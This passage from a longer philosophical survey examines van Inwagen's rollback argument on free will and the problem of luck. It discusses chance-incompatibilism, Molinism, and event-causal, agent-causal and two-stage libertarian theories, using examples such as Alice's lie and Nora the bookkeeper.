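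| 100,000 | 90,000 truths | 9,091 | 9.1% |

Each run is nine times as long as everything before it, so it outweighs the earlier results. The share of lies never stops swinging between about one eleventh and ten elevenths.

Van Inwagen admits that the proportion might fail to settle, but he thinks this becomes less and less likely as the replays go on. Buchak replies that nothing in his story makes failure to settle unlikely. Her series would be wildly improbable for a coin, and we can calculate how improbable because the coin has a fixed chance. If Alice's choice has no fixed chance, we can't make that calculation. Buchak accepts that if the proportion did settle, a definite chance would be the best explanation. But whether it would settle is a question about how the world works, and nobody can test it because nobody can replay the past.

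This defeats the derivation only for libertarians who deny that free choices have chances. According to *Libertarianism, the Rollback Argument, and the Objective Probability of Free Choices* (Furlong 2017), the assumption that free choices do have chances is widespread, and a libertarian who makes it has already granted what van Inwagen wanted to prove at this stage.

### Free choices without chances

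Buchak's objection leaves open a position she calls *chance-incompatibilism*, according to which an act cannot have been free at a time if, at that time, it had a definite objective chance of occurring. An objective chance is a feature of the world, not merely a measure of someone's ignorance. Chance-incompatibilists can still believe in free will if they deny that free acts have such chances beforehand.

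A choice that has no objective probability is different from one whose probability is unknown. A child weighs something even if nobody knows how much. But on the chance-incompatibilist's view, Alice's choice had no probability before she made it.

This may seem to conflict with quantum mechanics, which gives probabilities for what particles do. Buchak answers with an argument that the philosopher Alan Hájek developed for a different purpose. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, observes that the Born rule, the theory's basic rule for probabilities, gives only conditional ones. It gives the chance that an experimenter will find a particle "spin-up" *if* she measures its spin in a certain direction, but not the chance that she will make the measurement, which seems to be a free act.

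One could reply that the experimenter is made of atoms, so the theory should cover her too. Hájek answers that the Born rule could then give only the chance that she makes the measurement *given* that some further measurement is made on her. We would next need the chance of that further measurement, and so on without end.

The argument is weaker than it looks. Hájek himself says that most of the main interpretations of quantum mechanics, including Bohm's theory, the collapse theories and the many-worlds interpretation, give definite probabilities to measurements. The main exception he mentions is instrumentalism, which treats the theory as a device for calculating results and not a full description of the physical world. So the equations alone don't give a free act a chance, but most accounts of what the equations describe do. Buchak acknowledges this in a note, and claims only that physics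 has not settled the matter.

If Alice's choice has no chance, other chances must be missing too. Suppose some event in Alice's brain had an even chance of occurring, and she had an 80 percent chance of lying if it occurred and a 20 percent chance if it did not. Her overall chance of lying would then be half of 80 percent plus half of 20 percent, which is 50 percent. A chance-incompatibilist must therefore say that, for any event in her brain or elsewhere, at least one of these three figures does not exist. The movements of Alice's lips as she lies must also lack a chance, since they are part of the lie. Buchak recognises that a libertarian who thinks decisions are ordinary physical events may find it hard to say why these events lack chances when other physical events have them. Someone who thinks that agents themselves cause things has an easier answer, because agent-caused events could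 be the ones without chances.

Lacking a definite probability would not make an act free, either. If Mary freely forces Alice to lie, the lie may have had no definite probability beforehand, because Mary's act had none, but Alice does not lie freely.

### Do reasons bring probabilities with them?

Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, accepts Buchak's criticism of the derivation but thinks libertarians need probabilities anyway, because free agents act for reasons. Suppose Alice judges that her reasons for telling the truth greatly outweigh her reasons for lying. If she is rational, this judgement must make some difference to what she does. It cannot determine her choice, which is undetermined, so it must make telling the truth more likely. The same holds for all her reasons, and they influence her while she is still deliberating. So both options have some objective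 probability before she chooses.

Schlosser's argument allows Alice to act irrationally sometimes. She may judge that she ought to lie but tell the truth anyway, because her upbringing strongly inclines her to honesty. Both the judgement and the inclination still influence her, to different degrees. The argument requires only that, in an agent capable of acting rationally, the influence of reasons *tends* to reflect how strong the agent takes them to be.

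The probabilities he gets this way need not be precise. Perhaps the chance that Alice will lie is about one half, or perhaps lying is somewhat less likely than telling the truth and no exact number exists. Schlosser thinks this makes no difference to the objection. If an exact chance of 0.5 would make us doubt that the choice was up to her, a chance of roughly 0.5 should make us doubt it just as much. He therefore calls it "an empty victory" to deny that free choices have *definite* chances.

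Schlosser also says that an agent's reasons should keep the probabilities within a certain range. This is a problem for Buchak's series of replays, in which Alice always has the same reasons, yet the share of lies goes from 9 percent to 91 percent and back. If her reasons strongly favoured honesty, we would expect them to rule out nine thousand lies in a row, or at least make such a run very surprising.

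Schlosser admits that he has no proof of the step from reasons to probabilities, and that he cannot think of another way in which reasons could influence an undetermined choice to varying degrees. Vicens (2015), in *Objective Probabilities of Free Choice*, denies that we have to think of reasons in this way. She examines two motives for assigning probabilities to free choices: our feeling that some reasons incline us more strongly than others, and the wish to give reasons a place in the causal order. She finds that neither justifies *particular* objective probabilities. Schlosser could agree, as he needs only rough probabilities. Conti (2024), in *Against an Argument for Objective Probabilities of Undetermined Choices*, concludes that a closely related argument, which starts from the fact that we are usually more motivated to choose some options than others, is unsound.

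A libertarian could try to measure the strength of a reason by the effort it would take to resist it. One hill can be steeper than another without anyone having a definite chance of climbing either. But we expect people to climb the steeper hill less often, and if that expectation is right because of what hills and people are like, then climbing each hill has a rough objective probability. Schlosser's challenge therefore seems a good one. Denying that choices have even rough probabilities seems hard to accept, because it would mean that Alice's reasons could overwhelmingly favour honesty without making her any more likely to be honest.

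But he still needs the premise that a choice with an objective probability cannot be free. He does not claim that probabilities remove all control. If Alice's reasons raise the chance of her lying and then cause her to lie, she has the control involved in acting on one's reasons. As in his reply to Franklin, he thinks she still lacks control over *which* option she selects, because her reasons only bias the choice and, on many libertarian theories, nothing else in her settles it. This objection would be just as strong if the bias had no numerical strength. Like Mele's comparison of two worlds with the same past, it depends on the choice being open, not on its having a probability.

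### Would a probability have anything to explain?

Some libertarians accept that free choices have probabilities and deny that this matters. Timothy O'Connor, for example, supposes he has a 0.8 probability of deciding to join his students at the pub. He thinks he can still resist the inclination on any given evening. On his view, the probability is a guide to how often he would decide to go over a long series of such evenings, while he settles what happens on each one.

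In *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument*, Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020) reject this division of labour. They use "dual control" for an agent's power to settle which of two open options occurs. If Alice settles in this way whether she lies or tells the truth in each replay, she also settles the proportion of lies, because it depends only on those choices. There is then nothing left for a probability to explain, and we have no reason to suppose that it exists.

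They support this with the example of tossing a fair coin twice. Two of the four possible patterns (heads then tails, and tails then heads) give an even split and only one gives two heads, so we expect an even split more than two heads. They think this reasoning works only because chance selects the pattern, and that if someone directly settled how each toss landed, we couldn't learn what to expect by counting patterns.

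A defender of O'Connor might say that the probability influences how the agent uses her control on each occasion. Bernáth and Tőzsér reply with the example of a choice in which one option has a probability of 51 percent. Each replay starts in the same way and is independent of the others, so we must expect the same of every replay. They argue that we must therefore either expect the likelier option every time or have no expectation about any replay.

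This reply seems mistaken. If O'Connor is somewhat more inclined to go to the pub than to stay at home, the best guess about any single evening is that he will go, but we should not expect him to go on all of a hundred evenings. Bernáth and Tőzsér would answer that we can expect a mixture only if chance selects the pattern. But expecting a mixture requires only that each outcome have a probability and be independent of the others, and the dispute is about whether an agent can settle an outcome that has a probability.

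*A New Role for Rollbacks* also objects that even if Bernáth and Tőzsér's argument succeeds, it shows only that believers in dual control have no reason to posit these probabilities, not that dual control and the probabilities cannot exist together. It may be good practice not to believe in things that explain nothing, but such things might still exist, and probabilities could accompany free choices harmlessly.

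Their conclusion applies only to libertarians who want to exclude chance altogether. They think these libertarians should give up probabilities and follow Buchak, which brings back Schlosser's question about how reasons influence the choice. Other libertarians, such as Robert Kane, think a choice can be free even if chance helps produce it, as long as the chance comes at the right point in the agent's deliberation.

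### Probability incompatibilism

*A New Role for Rollbacks* defends a stronger thesis, *probability incompatibilism*, the view that free will could not exist in a world where objective probabilities govern everything. In such a world, the complete state of the world at any time, together with the laws of nature, fixes an exact probability for everything that might come later. The paper assumes that choices have probabilities and uses replays to ask what follows, so it escapes Buchak's objection to using replays to show that choices have probabilities.

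Suppose that Alice has a 30 percent chance of lying. She might lie or tell the truth in any single replay, but the law of large numbers now applies, so the share of lies over a very long series of replays is almost certain to be close to 30 percent. Alice apparently cannot change that share, because her state before choosing and the laws of nature have practically settled it. The paper compares this with the Consequence Argument, in which the past and the laws settle a determined agent's action.

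The paper then infers that Alice lacks an ability in each replay because she lacks it over the whole series. It compares her to an artist who designs a digital picture by choosing the colour of every pixel. If the artist could have chosen differently for each pixel, she could have made a very different picture. If someone said that she was free with every pixel but could not have used much less black overall, we would doubt that she was free with each one. Likewise, the paper argues, if Alice cannot change the overall share of lies, her ability to do otherwise in each replay is not the sort that free will requires.

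Randolph Clarke had described a counterexample to this kind of inference. Someone presses a red or a blue button a hundred times and must finish with 60 red presses and 40 blue, but on many occasions it still seems up to him which button he presses. The paper answers that the required totals are imposed from outside the individual presses, whereas the share of lies in the replays results entirely from what the individual choices are like. It restricts the inference to cases like the replays.

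Another objection is that Alice *could* produce a very different share, since this is extremely improbable but not impossible. The paper replies that we must disregard the tiniest probabilities. According to quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that a large object will vanish and reappear far away, but nobody would say that this might happen to a piece of furniture.

That reply proves too much. Suppose that Alice has an even chance of lying and makes her choice in 1,000 replays. Any exact order of lies and truths, including the one that actually occurs, then has a probability of 1 in 2^1000. If a tiny probability were enough to show that Alice was unable to produce a result, she would have been unable to do what she did. The paper considers only overall shares and treats exact orders differently, but then something other than the tiny probability has to explain why she is unable to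 change the share.

A simpler explanation is that the artist can see the picture so far and plan the rest, while Alice begins every replay with no memory of the others. An artist who forgot each pixel as soon as she coloured it, and came to the next with exactly the same taste for black, would produce a picture with a fairly predictable amount of black, and she could not aim at a different total. It is much less clear that she would lack freedom in colouring any one pixel. A probability incompatibilist can insist that she would, if objective probabilities govern her choices, but then the example of the ordinary artist does not independently support the thesis.

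Even the paper's conclusion offers libertarians limited help. It suggests that removing the probabilities would not make an agent free if she consists only of states and events, because nothing would control what those states and events leave open. Removing the probabilities would help only if the agent is herself a cause, in addition to those states and events.

All of this presupposes that probabilities help bring about the events they concern. On a rival view, a probability merely summarises how often things of a certain kind happen. The paper concedes that probabilities in that sense pose little threat to free will, since they would follow from the choices.

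### Three possible tallies

In a February 2022 blog post, the philosopher Alexander Pruss considers the replays as evidence. After a very large number of them, an observer must see one of three things: the share of replays in which Alice lies has settled on a value between 0 and 100 percent, she has done the same thing every time, or the share has kept changing without settling. Van Inwagen thinks a settled share would count against Alice's control.

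The possible results of an experiment cannot all count against the same hypothesis. So if a settled share would lower our confidence that Alice was in control, at least one of the other results, a unanimous tally or a share that never settles, would have to raise it. Pruss argues that neither would. A unanimous tally would, as before, suggest that something compelled her. If the share never settled but the results formed a pattern, Alice could not have produced it on purpose, since she would need to remember earlier replays. Results with no pattern look, if anything, more random than a share that settles. Pruss concludes that a settled share must be neutral or even favour control.

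His remark about memory bears on the idea that a free act may have no chance. Hájek imagined someone who tosses a coin for one day and refrains for one, then tosses for two days and refrains for two, then does each for four days, and so on, so that the share of days with a toss never settles. He took this as a sign that free acts may lack chances. But his agent keeps count of the days. Alice can't keep count of her replays, so if they followed Buchak's series, it would not be because she intended it. Buchak needs only that the series be possible, and it is, but it doesn't illustrate how free choice works.

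Pruss's argument depends on his claim that a unanimous tally would count against control. Many compatibilists would say the opposite, since they expect a person in full control to do what she thinks best every time. A commenter on the post made a similar objection, using the example of a man who would save his wife from death in every replay and seems to do so freely. Pruss replied that if the man has a reason not to save her that he takes seriously, we should expect a few exceptions, and if he has no such reason, he isn't choosing between two options. He added that a unanimous tally is evidence against control but doesn't rule it out.

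That answer will satisfy people who already think that free choice needs live alternatives. Pruss is entitled to rely on it, since van Inwagen's argument is meant to trouble those people. A compatibilist, however, can say that making the same choice in every replay is evidence of control, and that variation is evidence against it.

### Truths about what Alice would freely do

According to some libertarians, Alice would do the same thing in every replay and still be free. The idea comes from Luis de Molina, who wanted to explain how God can govern a world of free creatures. Hartman examines whether it answers van Inwagen. Molina's followers, the Molinists, believe in *counterfactuals of freedom*, which are truths about what a particular person would freely do in particular circumstances, whether or not she is ever in them. For Alice, one of these two statements is true:

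- If Alice were in this situation, she would freely tell the truth.
- If Alice were in this situation, she would freely lie.

Suppose the first statement is true. Every replay puts Alice back in the same situation, so she tells the truth all thousand times. Nothing forces her to, since the past and the laws allow her to lie and her reasons only incline her towards honesty. She is able to lie, and if she had lied, the second statement would have been true all along. The probability that she tells the truth is 1 given the true statement about her, but lower given only her character, reasons and circumstances.

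If Molinists are right, the proportion of replays in which Alice lies need not reflect how probable her reasons made lying. Their view also allows that some replay *could* end in a different action, as rollback incompatibilism requires, even if none *would*.

It is hard to explain what makes such a statement true. Alice's character and reasons don't, because they are compatible with either choice. Her actual choice can't be the general explanation, since many of these statements concern situations that never arise, and Molinists think they were all true before anyone was born. Molinists also hold that God does not decide which are true. Nothing in the world seems to make them true, which critics find unacceptable. Hartman notes that this problem resembles the chance objection itself. If nothing about Alice explains why the first statement is true of her and not the second, one may think she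 is merely lucky that it is.

Hartman thinks the Molinist answer fails even if there are true counterfactuals of freedom. Each one concerns one complete set of circumstances, including the whole previous history of the world. If a second situation differs from Alice's only in the swerve of a speck of dust before the Big Bang, there is a separate truth about what she would do in it. The truth about the first situation does not settle the second. Over a great many such situations, all exactly alike in everything that could matter to her, it is overwhelmingly likely that she would lie in some.

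We can imagine watching these situations on a row of screens instead of as replays. Alice would tell the truth on some screens and lie on others, with the same reasons and deliberation in each case, and we could ask van Inwagen's question about chance again. A Molinist could avoid this only by holding that Alice would act the same way in all the situations that differ only in irrelevant ways. But if nothing about her makes it true that she would act that way in any of them, it is hard to see why she would do so in all of them.

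## What could put an undetermined choice under the agent's control?

If replays of a free choice can turn out differently, libertarians have to explain how the agent controls the outcome of each one. Suppose that Nora, a bookkeeper, finds a mistake she made in a client's accounts and must decide whether to own up. She believes she ought to, but she dreads the embarrassment. Her reasons make owning up 90 percent likely without determining it, so in 1,000 replays from just before the decision, she owns up in about 900 and keeps quiet in about 100. What explains why she keeps quiet in those 100, if everything before the decision was the same?

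Nora's reasons explain why she usually owns up, so chance is less obvious here than in Alice's even split. But her reasons are the same in every replay, so they alone can't explain why she keeps quiet in some of them. A libertarian who agrees with Buchak that free choices don't have probabilities can ignore the figures, but still has to address those replays.

Libertarians deny that a determined Nora would be free, so they must show that an undetermined Nora with the same reasons has more control than the determined one. Compatibilists and sceptics make this demand, and libertarians generally accept it.

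### Reasons that cause a choice without fixing it

The simplest libertarian theory takes a good compatibilist account of free action and adds that the causes of the action don't determine it. On this theory, called *event-causal libertarianism*, a free choice is caused only by events and states such as the agent's beliefs and desires. Nora's belief that she ought to own up causes her to do so in the 900 replays, and her dread of embarrassment causes her silence in the 100. She acts intentionally and for a reason every time, so even her silences are unlike spasms. But the theory explains only what caused each silence, not why dread prevailed in one replay and duty in another.

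Franklin, as his dispute with Shabo showed, thinks it is enough that Nora was able to make either decision. Kane wanted a fuller answer. On his view, the outcome is undetermined because a torn person's effort to resist temptation is itself indeterminate. If Nora owns up, she succeeds in something she was trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his comparison with a man who hits a glass tabletop, trying to shatter it. Even if it is undetermined whether the glass will break, the man may well be responsible if it does.

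This covers the 900 replays but not the 100 in which Nora's effort fails. Kane therefore proposed that she makes two efforts at once, one to choose honesty and one to choose silence. Whichever she chooses, she has succeeded in something she was trying to do.

One objection in the encyclopedia is that it is unclear how trying to make a particular choice differs from trying to make up one's mind. Another is that trying to make two incompatible choices at once seems irrational. The second objection isn't decisive, since people sensibly apply for two full-time jobs when they can take only one. But a person can apply for a job before deciding whether to take it. It is harder to say what Nora does, besides deliberating, when she tries to decide to keep quiet.

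The tabletop comparison has a more serious weakness. We hold the man responsible for the broken glass because we assume that he swung at it freely, so Nora's efforts would also have to be free. Kane argues that they are, because a person's earlier free choices shaped the character her efforts come from, and because she endorses the result when an effort succeeds. But endorsement comes too late to make the effort free, and a child's earliest efforts have no earlier free choices behind them. Even if both of Nora's efforts are free, nothing she does makes one prevail over the other, so Kane's theory makes each outcome *hers* without giving her control over which one occurs.

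Mele suggests that earlier choices affect the odds as well. If Nora has often hidden her mistakes, she may be partly responsible for the 10 percent chance that she will hide this one. He accepts that this reasoning leads back to childhood, where responsibility must begin without such a history, but he thinks a little responsibility is easier to defend than a lot. A small boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy surely deserves some credit, even if he might have snatched it. This is plausible, and it helps explain why Nora keeps quiet in 100 replays rather than 10 or 400, but it doesn't explain why any particular replay is one of the 100.

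*Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection* (2021) examines whether three recent event-causal theories can answer the worry that undetermined physical processes we don't control produce our actions. It concludes that all three fail, although it finds one line of reply promising.

### The disappearing agent

Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, argues that event-causal libertarians leave the agent no role in settling which decision she makes. He imagines someone whose moral reasons for one option are as strong as her self-interested reasons for the other. The events that could cause her decision make both options equally probable, so they don't settle which one she chooses. Since the theory holds that only events cause anything, nothing else settles it either. She therefore doesn't settle it, and lacks the control that blame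 and praise require. Pereboom uses an even balance only as the clearest case, and thinks the same worry arises when the odds are uneven, as Nora's are.

He uses "settling" which option occurs to mean determining which one occurs, not necessarily by causing it, and making the difference to which one occurs. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, a doctoral thesis in genetics, reports an ambiguity that Mele found in the claim that nothing settles the decision. If the claim means that nothing about Nora *guarantees* what she will do, libertarians agree, because they think freedom requires this. If it means that nothing about her *accounts for* what she does, it is false of the 900 replays in which she owns up, since she had strong reasons to. The objection is most persuasive for the other 100, in which she kept quiet although her reasons made silence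 unlikely.

Randolph Clarke, in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”*, replies that Pereboom looks too early for what settles a choice. If nothing before three o'clock settles whether Nora decides to own up at three, and she then decides to, her deciding settles it, and nobody needs to do anything further. Clarke adds that this is true even if Nora's making a decision consists entirely of events within her. Those events could have occurred without producing the decision, so they don't settle the matter, but she does when she decides.

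Mark Balaguer gives a similar answer, using the example of Ralph, who is torn between staying in Mayberry to marry and moving to New York to play for the Giants. Balaguer says that in every replay Ralph himself chooses, consciously and on purpose, and that we couldn't want more control than this over a torn decision. Mele points out that we credit a basketball player, not his intentions or skills, with sinking a free throw.

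Pereboom doesn't object to these ways of talking. But event-causal libertarians think control is a matter of causation, and a decision doesn't cause itself. They must therefore explain what gives Ralph control over which decision he makes, and they can appeal only to events that leave both decisions open.

Pereboom's own account of settling makes this objection harder to press than he acknowledges. On his account, it is sufficient for a person to settle whether she does something that certain reasons of hers cause her to do it and the absence of those reasons would not have caused her to do it. He means this condition to cover determined agents too. Nora, whose choice is undetermined, appears to meet it, because her sense of duty causes her to own up and its absence would not have. Pereboom could add that the reasons must determine the action, but then he would be assuming that no event-causal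 libertarian can be right.

So Clarke seems to win the argument about settling, but the win is modest. If making a decision is enough to settle a matter, then, as Clarke himself says, an agent who settles things need not have any special control over them. Nora settles the matter by owning up in one world and by keeping quiet in another with the same past, and the difference between the two may still look like luck.

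Another reply to Pereboom is to identify something within the agent that plays the agent's role in making the choice. The philosopher David Velleman proposed that a standing desire to act on the best reasons plays this role, and Franklin developed the idea. Pereboom objects that if Ralph's reasons are evenly balanced, this desire favours neither option and so can't settle his choice. In Nora's case, the desire does favour owning up, but in the 100 replays her dread overrides it, so she acts against the part of her that is supposed to stand for the agent. The undetermined Nora then differs from a Nora causally determined to own up mainly in having a chance of failing.

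Some libertarians reject the assumption that control is causal. Ginet, for example, thinks that a free decision has no cause. On his view, a mental act is the agent's own if it seems to her that she is directly making it happen. He can still say that she acts for a reason. In one of his examples, a woman enters a room where a friend is asleep, wanting both to fetch her glasses and to wake him. She enters for the sake of the glasses if, as she goes in, she remembers wanting them and intends her entering to satisfy that wish. Similarly, Nora could keep quiet *in order to* avoid embarrassment, though her dread didn't cause her silence.

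But suppose the wish for company moved the woman and the wish for her glasses had no influence. She would then be wrong about why she went in, whatever she intended. Ginet also accepts that someone could produce an event with the right feeling by stimulating a person's brain, as the device in Clara's head might. So the feeling of making a decision isn't enough for control over it.

### Adding the agent as a cause

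*Agent-causal* libertarians think that the missing cause is Nora herself, who is a persisting thing rather than an event. When she decides freely, she causes something without anything determining her to cause it. Her causing is supposed to be basic, which means it doesn't consist of events within her doing the causing. A wrecking ball, by contrast, knocks down a wall only because its movement does.

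On O'Connor's theory, Nora's decision is her causing herself to have an intention, and her reasons don't cause that intention. She intends to own up so as to be honest, and her reasons explain this intention because its content refers to them. The encyclopedia compares this with dry brush, which explains why lightning started a fire because its dryness helped to cause the fire. It would be odd if reasons explained decisions in an entirely different way. The objection is stronger in Nora's case, because her reasons have to make owning up nine times as likely as silence.

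Clarke worked out a combined theory to deal with this, though he didn't endorse it. On this theory, Nora's reasons cause her decision without determining it, and Nora causes it too. By a law of nature, neither decision can occur unless she causes it. Her reasons set the probability of each decision, and she selects one.

On either theory, the explanation of the 100 replays is that Nora caused her silence in them. Van Inwagen replies, as before, that the next outcome would still look like chance to an observer of the replays. It doesn't help the observer to learn that Nora, and not her beliefs and desires, will cause that outcome.

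Meghan Griffith, who defends agent causation, answers that van Inwagen has mischaracterised the problem of chance, and that agent causation does much to remove the problem once we describe it properly. Pereboom doubts that agent-causal powers exist, but he thinks they would deal with luck. He imagines two worlds that are alike until the moment of choice, when Nora owns up in only one of them. The worlds differ because she exercises her power differently in each. He thinks her control lies in that exercise, so it doesn't require any earlier difference between the worlds.

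Clarke disagrees, because in his view agent causation alone doesn't solve the problem. Even if the agent causes her decision in both worlds as a basic matter, free of any law of nature, the difference between her causing one decision and her causing the other can still seem a matter of luck. Showing that it isn't takes a further argument.

Griffith and Pereboom have a good answer to the question of who or what produced the silence in a given replay, but nobody can explain why Nora caused silence that time and honesty the next. A libertarian can say that control requires only an answer to the first question. But Balaguer also says that the agent does the choosing, without appealing to a special kind of causation. Agent causation adds a guarantee that "Nora chose" doesn't reduce to "some of Nora's mental states happened to cause the choice".

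Even that guarantee is weaker if all things cause their effects in this basic way, as a growing number of philosophers think. An electron would then be an undetermined cause of what it does, just as Nora is. Nora would differ from the electron because she acts for reasons, but event-causal libertarians can say this too.

Agent causes must also fit with physics. Pereboom considers a large class of possible actions whose physical parts each have a probability of 0.32 according to the laws, so we should expect people to perform about 32 percent of them. If free agents settle each case independently of the laws, it would be a wild coincidence for their choices to match that frequency. The same would apply to choices like Nora's. Goff, in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, imagines that physics gives him a 90 percent chance of watering his dragon tree. He thinks that if it is really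 up to him whether he waters it, physics can't fix how likely he is to do it, and that fixing the probability constrains him no less than fixing the act.

Clarke's combined theory avoids the coincidence by tying the agent's causing of a choice to the probabilities her reasons supply. But Nora then chooses according to odds she doesn't set, at least not in this decision. This may not be a problem if, as O'Connor thinks, she needs control only over each choice and not over the long-run tally, but it is a serious problem for anyone who shares Goff's intuition.

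### Asking only for the power to refrain

Steward also believes that agents are causes, but her main answer to the chance objection is to attribute less power to them. Potter describes her example of a man deciding whether to move in with his girlfriend when everything he wants and values favours it. The ability to decide at the last instant *not* to move in, which a libertarian might insist he has, would be a danger to him rather than a freedom. Such a decision would be "a kind of mad irruption" into his mental life, in Steward's phrase. The man needs only the power to refrain from deciding at that moment. He might go on thinking, or put the decision off until after supper.

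His replays, like those of the parent at the burning house, could therefore all have the same outcome, apart from timing and manner. If Nora has fully made up her mind to own up, Steward would want her freedom to depend on replays in which she hasn't spoken yet at three o'clock, not on the 100 in which she decides against it.

Stockdale argues that Steward still faces the problem of luck now that she appeals to the ability to refrain rather than the ability to do something else. Suppose two worlds are alike until three o'clock, when Nora owns up in one and refrains in the other. Nothing earlier explains the difference, so it seems as much a matter of luck as if she had done something else instead. He also suggests that the power to settle things, as Steward describes it, isn't robust enough to support moral responsibility.

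The first criticism seems correct, because Mele's comparison of two worlds works for any pair of open alternatives. But Steward's answer still helps, because it is alarming if luck makes a person act against her own judgement, but not if it makes her hesitate for a few seconds. An agent can also be reasonable in both of the worlds that Stockdale compares. Steward's answer is therefore better as a defence of agency than of blame, since we would blame Nora for keeping quiet, not for speaking a minute late.

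### Chance in what comes to mind

Mele, Ekstrom and Daniel Dennett have developed or sketched *two-stage* theories, in which chance comes in before the choice itself, as when it is undetermined whether James will remember his friend on Oxford Street.

Suppose it is undetermined whether Nora will remember that the client could be fined for the mistake, with a 90 percent chance that she will. If she remembers, she is certain to conclude that she must own up, and if she doesn't, that the matter can wait. The result of 1,000 replays then depends on whether they start before or after the point at which she remembers or fails to.

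| Where the replays start | Nora owns up | Nora keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Before she begins to think about it | About 900 | About 100 |
| After she has remembered the fine | 1,000 | 0 |
| After she has finished thinking without remembering it | 0 | 1,000 |

This explains the 100 silences clearly, since they happened because a thought didn't occur to Nora. She also stays rational, because she always does what she judges best given what she has in mind. Mele allows chance only in whether certain beliefs come to mind, and only for beliefs whose coming to mind a person wouldn't control even if determinism were true. A determined Nora couldn't choose which memories come to her either, so the chance takes no control away from her.

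Ekstrom puts the chance slightly later. On her theory, an agent is her considered preferences and beliefs together with her faculty for forming them. Considerations cause her to form a preference but don't determine that she will, and the preference then determines her action. So the action comes from part of the agent herself, and she could have prevented the action by not forming the preference.

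These theories meet the minimal requirement that replaying the same past could lead to a different action. But according to Mele, typical libertarians want the agent to be able to decide otherwise right up to the moment of decision, and the theories in the second and third rows of the table rule that out.

Two-stage theories are also hard to combine with the usual argument for incompatibilism. On this story, it isn't up to Nora whether she remembers the fine, and it isn't up to her whether she owns up if she remembers it. The kind of transfer rule used in the Consequence Argument then implies that it isn't up to her whether she owns up. A defender of two-stage theories must say that the rule fails when chance, rather than the distant past, supplies the thought. But a libertarian who gives up the rule loses a main reason for thinking that determinism threatens freedom.

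Mele claims that the chance gives Nora what he calls *ultimate control*. An agent has this only if conditions wholly outside her do not guarantee her decision at any time before she makes it. That is a real difference from determinism, but it is odd to call it control, because it means that nothing else fixed what Nora would do, and she could neither predict nor influence the event that made the difference.

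### Deciding as a process

McCall and Lowe think van Inwagen puts the indeterminism "in the wrong place" in his replays, because he attaches it to a single act of choice. If deliberation is an undetermined process, the indeterminism need not occur at a single moment, whether at the choice or in an earlier thought.

Potter and the geneticist Kevin Mitchell develop this idea in "Chance, Choice, and Control", a chapter of Potter's thesis. They start from the claim that the universe is not deterministic, which Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) defend on physical grounds in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*. Potter and Mitchell think the future is indefinite throughout, whereas many philosophers imagine an otherwise deterministic world that random events occasionally disturb. On their account, the state of Nora's brain and the laws of physics leave a range of possible futures, and the organisation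 of her brain and body narrows that range. She can't direct every molecule, but she doesn't need to, just as a computer program doesn't need to control each electron.

On their account, reasons have no fixed weights before Nora starts to deliberate. She works out how much each one matters by imagining outcomes, comparing them and reconsidering. They therefore deny that, before she deliberated, she had any definite probability of owning up. They argue that her brain would otherwise have to store odds in advance for every situation she might ever meet, which is more than any brain could hold.

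This argument seems not to apply to the replays, which return Nora to the same state in the same situation each time. She can have some chance of owning up in that situation without her brain storing that chance, just as a cloud can have some chance of producing rain without containing a table of probabilities. Potter and Mitchell have a stronger argument when they rely on Buchak's point that van Inwagen assumes the probabilities he claims to find.

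They explain the silent replays by saying that Nora's weighing came out differently. So there is a good reason why she chose as she did rather than otherwise, because by the end she cared more about one consideration than the other. They admit that she doesn't fully control the weighing, because it is noisy. But they say that people generally have enough control to make sure that what they want happens, at the level of detail that matters to them.

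That is a convincing description of reaching for a cup, where the exact path of the hand is unimportant. It fits Nora less well, because whether she owns up matters a great deal to her, and that is what varies between replays. Potter and Mitchell could answer that she has no settled wish until she has finished weighing. But then how was it up to her that the weighing favoured silence, when it began from the same reasons each time? Spreading the chance over several minutes doesn't by itself give her control over the outcome.

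They give up the power to choose otherwise at the last instant, which they regard as incoherent and not worth having. Once Nora's deliberation has moved decisively towards owning up, she can't suddenly decide to keep quiet, though she may hold back, think again and gradually change her mind. So replays from early in her deliberation could end differently, while replays from the final moment would all end in the same decision, as they do on Mele's proposal.

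The philosopher Thomas Clark (not Randolph Clarke) replied in October 2025 in *The Disutility of Indeterminism*. He agrees that evolved agents have robust powers to control what they do, but thinks an open future adds nothing to those powers. Potter and Mitchell themselves describe indeterminism as something an agent must constrain to be in control. He also asks why anyone would want the power to act otherwise than her character, desires and deliberation lead her to act, since using it would only make the choice less hers.

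In this reply, Thomas Clark says that controlling a choice means necessitating it. Libertarians deny this, and ordinary cases support them. A good archer controls her shots even if some miss. But libertarians need the stronger claim that indeterminism gives an agent more control, and the archer doesn't have *more* control because some of her shots miss.

Potter and Mitchell argue that indeterminism helps. If the laws governing particles fixed everything, they say, nothing would be left for an organism as a whole to affect, whereas an indefinite future leaves some "causal slack". Their comparison with the computer counts against this argument. A program would direct the flow of electrons just as well if the laws of physics were deterministic, and engineers generally want as little slack as possible. If whole things can be causes only where the laws leave a gap, programs in a deterministic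 world cause nothing. Most people would find that harder to believe than that Nora could be in control in such a world.

### More control, or only as much?

The encyclopedia illustrates the difficulty with Elena, who judges that one option is better and chooses it. If her judgement determined her choice, incompatibilists say, the choice was not up to her. If the same judgement instead caused the same choice without determining it, she would do what she did before, for the same reasons. The only difference would be that she had a chance of choosing otherwise. Kane answers that Elena would then have *dual* control, which she can exercise in either of two ways. But if "can" means only that there was a chance she would exercise her control differently, it isn't clear why that chance makes the choice any more up to her.

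McKenna (2025) argues that compatibilists face the same problem of luck, even though they don't need indeterminism. Neil Levy had reached a similar conclusion in *The luck problem for compatibilists*, although he thought the compatibilists' version of the problem was less serious taken by itself.

Most compatibilists do not say that freedom requires determinism, since a discovery in physics could then reveal that nobody had ever been free. They must therefore say whether Nora acts freely when she has a 90 percent chance of owning up, and what gives her control over the outcome. The standard answer is that she is responsive to reasons, meaning that she would recognise and act on different reasons in other situations. But she has this responsiveness in all 1,000 replays, so it can't explain why she doesn't own up in 100 of them. McKenna argues that responsiveness to reasons is not enough to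 remove the problem, and he proposes a new strategy for compatibilists.

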